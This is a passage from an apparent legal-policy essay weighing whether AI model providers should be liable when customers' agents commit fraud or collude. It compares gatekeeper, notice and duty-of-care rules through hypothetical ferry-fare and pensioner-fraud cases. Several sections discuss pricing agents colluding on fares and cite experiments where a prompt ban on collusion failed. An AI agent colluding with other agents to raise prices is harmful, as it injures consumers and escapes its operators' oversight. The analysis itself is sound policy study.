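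The other model bill covers only catastrophic harm, so it would probably not apply to overpriced ferry tickets. It would make developers strictly liable and exempt deployers. The Future of Life Institute would also hold a developer that releases a model's weights liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving any version of the model.

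## Whether facilitator liability would be fair to providers

The bills before Congress disagree about whether a developer should pay for harm that it neither intended nor knew about. Behind that dispute is a question of fairness: should a provider answer for what its customers' agents do together? The case for liability has five premises:

1. The provider contributes causally to the harm.
2. It knows about the harm, or could cheaply find out.
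3. It can prevent the harm at reasonable cost.
4. Nobody else is better placed to prevent it.
5. Liability would lead providers to prevent harm instead of withdrawing useful services.

None of these premises says that the provider chose to do anything wrong. Whether that omission matters depends on what liability is for.

### Preventing a wrong and joining one

On one view, liability is an incentive. Suppose a bakery's vans do $1,000 of damage a year to a neighbour's wall. The bakery could prevent it by spending $100 on mirrors, while the neighbour would have to spend $600 to move the wall. If the bakery has to pay for the damage, it will buy the mirrors. Economists call the bakery the cheapest cost avoider. The Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* credits the idea to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, turned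 it into a rule for courts. Under their test, a judge decides only which party was better placed to weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm and act on the result, rather than doing the weighing as in Learned Hand's formula.

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) applied similar reasoning to people who are neither the main wrongdoers nor the main beneficiaries. He defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, as an accountant can by refusing to approve false accounts. He argued that it works best when ordinary penalties cannot deter the wrongdoer, and when the gatekeeper can detect the misconduct at reasonable cost and stop it reliably even if the wrongdoer looks for another supplier. Ordinary penalties have little effect on a gang of swindlers abroad, but a provider that turns the gang away may not stop it, because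 the gang could use many other models.

The other view starts from how the law treats accomplices, who receive much the same penalty and stigma as the person who commits the wrong. The law professor Sanford Kadish argued in 1985 that people do not usually regard one person's free choice as the effect of another's act. A helper therefore shares responsibility for a crime because he chose to further it. A landlady who could easily have noticed that her lodger was forging banknotes made no such choice, even if she was better placed than anyone else to prevent the forgery.

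These views conflict less than they seem to, because they justify different consequences. A verdict that a company aided a fraud marks it as dishonest in a way that an order to compensate victims for a missed precaution does not. The incentive view can therefore support a civil duty to take precautions, but it cannot justify calling a careless provider an accomplice. A legislature that wants providers to prevent harm should create that duty explicitly instead of stretching the law of aiding and abetting.

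### What the provider contributes

In the fraud case, the provider's model writes the words that deceive the pensioners. Yao points out that a person who asks a model to draft an email still decides whether to send it. An agent can send the message itself, so there may be no human check between the model's output and the victim. This puts a model provider closer to the harm than the maker of a word processor.

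However, the gang also needs telephones, electricity and bank accounts, so a causal contribution alone does not distinguish the provider from other suppliers. The gang might also have obtained equally good messages from a rival's model. That is a reason to doubt that liability would prevent much harm, but it is a poor moral excuse, because if four providers offered such models, each could cite the other three and none would be responsible.

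Kadish's point about free choice gives the provider a stronger defense in the fraud case than in ferry version B. The gang chose to defraud pensioners, but no ferry manager chose to fix fares, so fewer human decisions separate the model's training from the harm in the ferry case. The managers did choose the agents' goals and tools, though, and they kept the extra revenue.

The company responsible for a price increase can also be different from the one that profits most from it. In Lee's mixed markets, sellers using Gemini tended to set the highest opening prices and keep prices up, but they earned less of the extra profit than sellers using Claude or DeepSeek, whose prices were a few cents lower. A rule based on causal contribution might therefore penalise the provider whose model led prices up, even though another provider's customers gained most.

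### One model behind many agents

Supporters of provider liability can argue that a provider's contribution is special when many agents use its model, a situation researchers call algorithmic monoculture. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised the problem in 2021. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent but noisier judgments would, because the failures are correlated.

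Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject one good applicant in ten. The chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is one in ten billion if their mistakes are independent, but one in ten if they all use the same rule. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes how Bommasani and colleagues extended this concern about shared errors to foundation models, arguing that a shared model spreads its biases to every application built on it. The provider is then the one party connected to all the failures.

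But models from different providers also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. Two models from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more often. More accurate models also agreed more, even when different companies had made them.

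Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by up to twenty firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With twenty firms, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interviews if the firms had ranked them independently and at random. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent received none. Some applicants are weaker, so not all of these rejections are errors. But much of the agreement between firms would remain if each used a different model, even though no single provider would serve them all.

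Agreement between models may not indicate a shared flaw, just as two pupils can both miss the hardest questions on an exam without copying from each other. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found that estimates of excess agreement between models shrank greatly after they adjusted for the difficulty of each question, and some became slightly negative. But this adjustment can hide a real problem. When they examined only OpenAI's models, the method attributed the models' shared mistakes to hard questions, and the agreement became visible only after they added other companies' models.

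A court would face the same difficulty if ten ferries left at the same time. The tide might make eight o'clock the obvious choice for any captain, or the model might have an unusual tendency to choose it. To distinguish responsibility from correlation, the court should ask whether the harm would have been smaller if some agents had used other models, and whether the provider could have discovered and changed the shared tendency. In the harbour collisions, the answer to both questions might be yes for a provider that never ran ten copies together. In version C, the evidence that sharing a model raises fares is mixed.

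A popular model justifies more testing, because a flaw in it can affect more people at once. But having many customers doesn't make a provider a participant in their wrongs. Each ferry company chose the model separately, and the provider has no more control over any of them than it would with only one customer.

### The cost of knowing

A hosted provider processes every message, so it may be able to learn easily what its customers are doing. Ganuza and Gómez (2005), in *Should We Trust the Gatekeepers?*, examined a similar problem with auditors and lawyers. In their model, a gatekeeper sometimes sees that a client is corrupt but can pretend that it saw nothing, and a court cannot tell what it saw.

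If the gatekeeper cannot tell honest clients from corrupt ones, the best level of effort, x, minimises (1 − α)L(x) + C(x), where α is the probability that the client is honest, L(x) is the expected loss from a corrupt client, and C(x) is the cost of the effort. Suppose that spending x dollars on checking a fraudulent account reduces the loss it causes to $10,000/(1 + x). If the provider knows that an account is fraudulent, it should spend $99 on checking it. If one account in a hundred is fraudulent and the provider cannot tell which, it should spend $9 on each. If the rate is one in ten thousand, it should spend nothing.

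Ganuza and Gómez conclude that a general standard of conduct may be enough, so courts need not establish what the gatekeeper saw. They argue that the law should therefore give less weight to the distinction between knowing and careless failures. This seriously challenges the knowledge requirements of aiding and abetting, though the argument concerns incentives and does not address the accomplice's choice. It also assumes that a court or regulator can set the right standard. Such standards have had a long time to develop in auditing, but not in the monitoring of AI agents.

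Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy. Customers tell models about illnesses, legal disputes and unpublished inventions, and some honest customers would stop using the service for sensitive work if the provider searched their accounts for signs of a gang. Kolt adds that monitoring may be ineffective when agents operate very quickly and make decisions that people cannot interpret. This objection is stronger for agents whose fares happen to rise together than for a gang whose messages make its plan clear.

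### The cost of stopping it

Closing an account after an investigator has confirmed a fraud costs the provider little, but screening every request is much more expensive. The detector described earlier found 90 of 100 frauds in a million conversations and wrongly flagged 9,999 innocent ones. If each fraud would have cost a pensioner $5,000, refusing every flagged request would save $450,000. The refusals would be worthwhile only if each wrongful one cost the customer less than about $45 on average. If half of the swindlers moved to another model and succeeded there, the threshold would fall to about $22.50.

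Most wrongful refusals probably do less harm than this, because the customer can rephrase the request. Screening for fraud may therefore be reasonable, even though wrongful refusals would disproportionately affect people such as bank staff who write genuine warnings about suspicious payments. Screening for collusion is harder to justify, because a request to maximise a ferry company's revenue is lawful and gives almost no indication of what the company's agent will later do.

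A provider might instead train or instruct its model not to collude. The instruction that Keppo and colleagues gave their agents worked very well. But Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which pairs of sellers chose how much to produce. Prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, while external enforcement did. A court should not assume that one sentence in a system prompt would have protected the passengers, but it could reasonably expect a provider that sells fare-setting agents to test whether such a sentence works.

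### Who is better placed

In the fraud case, the gang will not police itself, so the provider has to be compared with the other companies the gang uses. *The promise of Internet intermediary liability* gives three reasons why online intermediaries are often the cheapest cost avoiders: they are easy to identify, they can monitor users more cheaply than offline businesses could, and their users' anonymity makes other remedies less effective. All three apply to a hosted model. The EU's AI Act also relies heavily on providers, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the Act's most demanding duties to prevent misuse fall on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models.

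Banks may still be better placed than model providers to stop this kind of fraud. Mann argues that payment companies are effective gatekeepers because there are few of them and wrongdoers struggle to replace them. A gang can switch models in an afternoon, but it still needs an account to receive the pensioners' money. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of frauds like this one, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost equally. The provider has a useful role because it sees the deception before the banks do, but making it bear the whole loss would be hard to justify.

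In versions B and D, the ferry companies are better placed than the provider of a general model to prevent collusion. They can read their own agents' messages, instruct the agents not to contact competitors, and check the fares before publishing them. Version E is different because the provider designed the data pooling and can remove it more easily than any customer could.

### What earlier rules did to lawful users

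Earlier rules for online intermediaries provide some evidence of how liability affects useful services. Under notice-and-takedown rules, a company that hosts other people's content keeps its protection from liability if it removes unlawful material after a complaint. In 2004 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom posted a text from 1871, long out of copyright, with ten internet providers, then sent each a complaint from a fictitious copyright society. Seven removed the text.

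That was a small test, but later research on real complaints also found many errors. In 2016 Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a sample from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them sent to Google's search service. In about 4 per cent of the sample, the targeted material did not match the work the sender claimed to own, and another 28 per cent of requests were questionable for other reasons. The study measured faulty requests, so it does not show how often companies removed lawful material. But a host that faces liability for refusing a request, and none for granting it, has little reason to examine it closely.

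The United States tried a different approach in April 2018 with FOSTA, which made it a crime to run an online service with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution and removed some of Section 230's protection for websites in sex trafficking cases. Craigslist closed its personal ads within days of Congress passing the bill, although the new crime required intent. By June 2021, federal prosecutors had used the new criminal provision only once, according to *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the GAO, the US government's audit office. Prosecutors explained that the law was new and that they had succeeded with older ones. The GAO also found that FOSTA and the seizure of Backpage in April 2018 led many platform operators to move overseas.

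Blunt and Wolf's *Erased* (Hacking//Hustling, 2020) surveyed 98 sex workers who worked online and 38 who worked mainly on the street, and found that most were worse off financially and less able to screen clients. *Sex Sells But Not Online* reports that about 72 per cent of the online group described greater economic instability and about 34 per cent described more violence from clients. The sample was small and had no comparison group, and the figures cannot separate FOSTA's effects from those of Backpage's closure. But Craigslist's decision is good evidence that a company may abandon a service when the legal risk is unclear and the service earns little.

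A model provider has more to lose from refusing customers, because selling access is its main business. It would probably keep serving large companies and drop smaller or riskier customers. Many banks responded to money-laundering rules by closing the accounts of whole categories of customers. Liability would also favour large providers. A monitoring team that costs $5 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of revenue from a provider with annual sales of $5 billion, but 25 per cent from one with sales of $20 million.

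Developers that release their weights cannot monitor how people use their models. File-sharing networks created a similar problem for earlier internet law. Jonathan Zittrain's *A History of Online Gatekeeping* describes that law as depending on intermediaries that carried, hosted or indexed other people's content. If the law held developers that release weights responsible for all later misuse, many would stop releasing them. Researchers and small firms would lose useful models, while a gang misusing a model could keep the copies it already had or use one from a country with no such rule.

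This evidence supports precise rules but not immunity. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) reject both broad immunity and broad liability in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, and recommend rules that encourage investment in particular safety mechanisms. Three designs show how such rules might work.

### Liability for purpose or tailoring

The narrowest design would make a provider liable only if it encouraged the wrong or tailored its service to that wrong. *Cox* already applies a similar rule in copyright. This design is consistent with the view that an accomplice must choose to join a wrong, and it gives providers no reason to read more of their customers' messages. It also would not make developers of open-weight models liable unless they promote misuse.

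In version D, the provider would owe the passengers nothing. Its monitoring flagged the agents' messages, but it neither encouraged the collusion nor adapted its model to it. The pensioners would also lose, even if an investigator had read the gang's messages and left the accounts open for three months. That result is hard to defend, because by then the provider knew about a specific fraud and could easily have ended its own part in it. A court might infer from a long enough delay that the provider wanted the business, but the pensioners shouldn't have to prove that when the failure to act is so clear.

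### Liability after specific notice

A broader design would make the provider liable if it received specific notice of a wrong and failed to act within a set time. Suppose a bank sends the provider the gang's messages on 1 March, the deadline is 3 March, and the provider closes the accounts on 24 March. If the gang took $100,000 a week, the provider would owe the $300,000 lost after the deadline and nothing for earlier losses.

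The gang could return under new names. Mann describes a "hot list" scheme that bars an intermediary from dealing with listed parties, and a similar rule could require the provider to block the gang's known payment cards. To limit wrongful closures, a notice should include the messages complained of, the customer should have a chance to reply, and anyone who knowingly sends a false notice should pay for the damage. Without these safeguards, a ferry company could use a complaint to shut down a rival's agents on a holiday weekend.

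Version D depends on whether the provider's own alert counts as notice. The provider could ignore what its monitoring finds if only outside complaints count, but it would have a reason to stop monitoring if every alert counts. A sensible compromise would treat the provider as having notice once a staff member confirms the finding, or once an alert has gone unreviewed for longer than the provider's own procedures allow. The provider could then meet its duty at little expense by telling the ferry companies what their agents had agreed.

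American copyright law has a rule of this kind for companies that host other people's material. Mukherjee and Chang explain that a host loses protection if it ignores obvious signs of infringement ("red flags") or profits from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. They suggest that an AI system's capacity to predict outcomes could help prove that the company had "red flag" knowledge. For a general model, this could defeat the purpose of requiring notice, since claimants could argue that a model always predicts the effect of a message it writes.

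A notice rule would have little effect on open weights, beyond requiring the developer to stop any further help to the gang.

### A duty of care with a safe harbour

The broadest design would require providers to take reasonable care to detect and stop misuse, and protect those that monitor properly. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) describes ways to remove a company's incentive not to monitor its own staff. One is to make the company liable only if it fails to monitor reasonably. Another is to prevent claimants from using the results of its monitoring, as some environmental laws do for companies that audit their own pollution.

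It is hard to decide how much the safe harbour should cover. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) examined a proposal to give immunity to professionals who report suspicions about their clients. Narrow immunity may expose a professional to further liability, because his report proves that he had noticed warning signs, while broad immunity lets him file a report and stop checking. A reasonable middle course would protect a model provider that monitors, reviews serious alerts promptly and acts on what it confirms, but not one that only monitors.

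In version D, the provider would therefore lose its protection if it did not answer the flagged messages. The passengers would still have to prove that a timely response would have lowered their fares, and the statute would have to cover purely financial losses, which ordinary negligence law usually excludes. The ferry companies should bear most of the loss, because they received the extra revenue and could have read the same messages.

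In the fraud case, a provider would be liable for ignoring obvious links between the gang's accounts, such as a shared payment card, even if nobody on its staff knew of the fraud, but not for missing the gang after making reasonable comparisons. Tuch suggests that gatekeepers who work on the same transaction should share their suspicions with one another. Model providers could similarly share confirmed fraud accounts, which would help against a gang that uses several providers, though wrongly identified customers might then lose access everywhere.

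A duty of care also needs a limit on damages. The gang might have paid the provider $2,000 for access while taking $5 million from pensioners. Ganuza and Gómez mention proposals to cap a gatekeeper's liability at a multiple of its revenue from the client or at a percentage of the client's liability. A cap of a hundred times revenue would limit the provider's liability to $200,000, and a cap of 10 per cent of the gang's liability would limit it to $500,000. Either amount would exceed the cost of reviewing a few suspicious accounts, but the provider would not have to cover all the losses from its customers' crimes.

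For developers that release weights, a duty of care could apply only to what they do before release, such as testing how easily a user can remove the model's safeguards. A safe harbour that required continuous monitoring would exclude all of these developers. The Code of Practice could be a starting point for hosted models, and *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) predicts that providers who follow it will expect less liability in return. The same paper notes that courts took more than a decade to settle the liability of search engines.

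Until there are tested standards for monitoring agents, the notice design is the fairest general rule for hosted models. It requires a provider to act only when it has specific information and can act easily, which is when the premises that providers know about harm and can prevent it are strongest. A legislature could add a capped duty to look for particular harms, beginning with fraud against consumers, who, unlike the ferry companies, cannot protect themselves.
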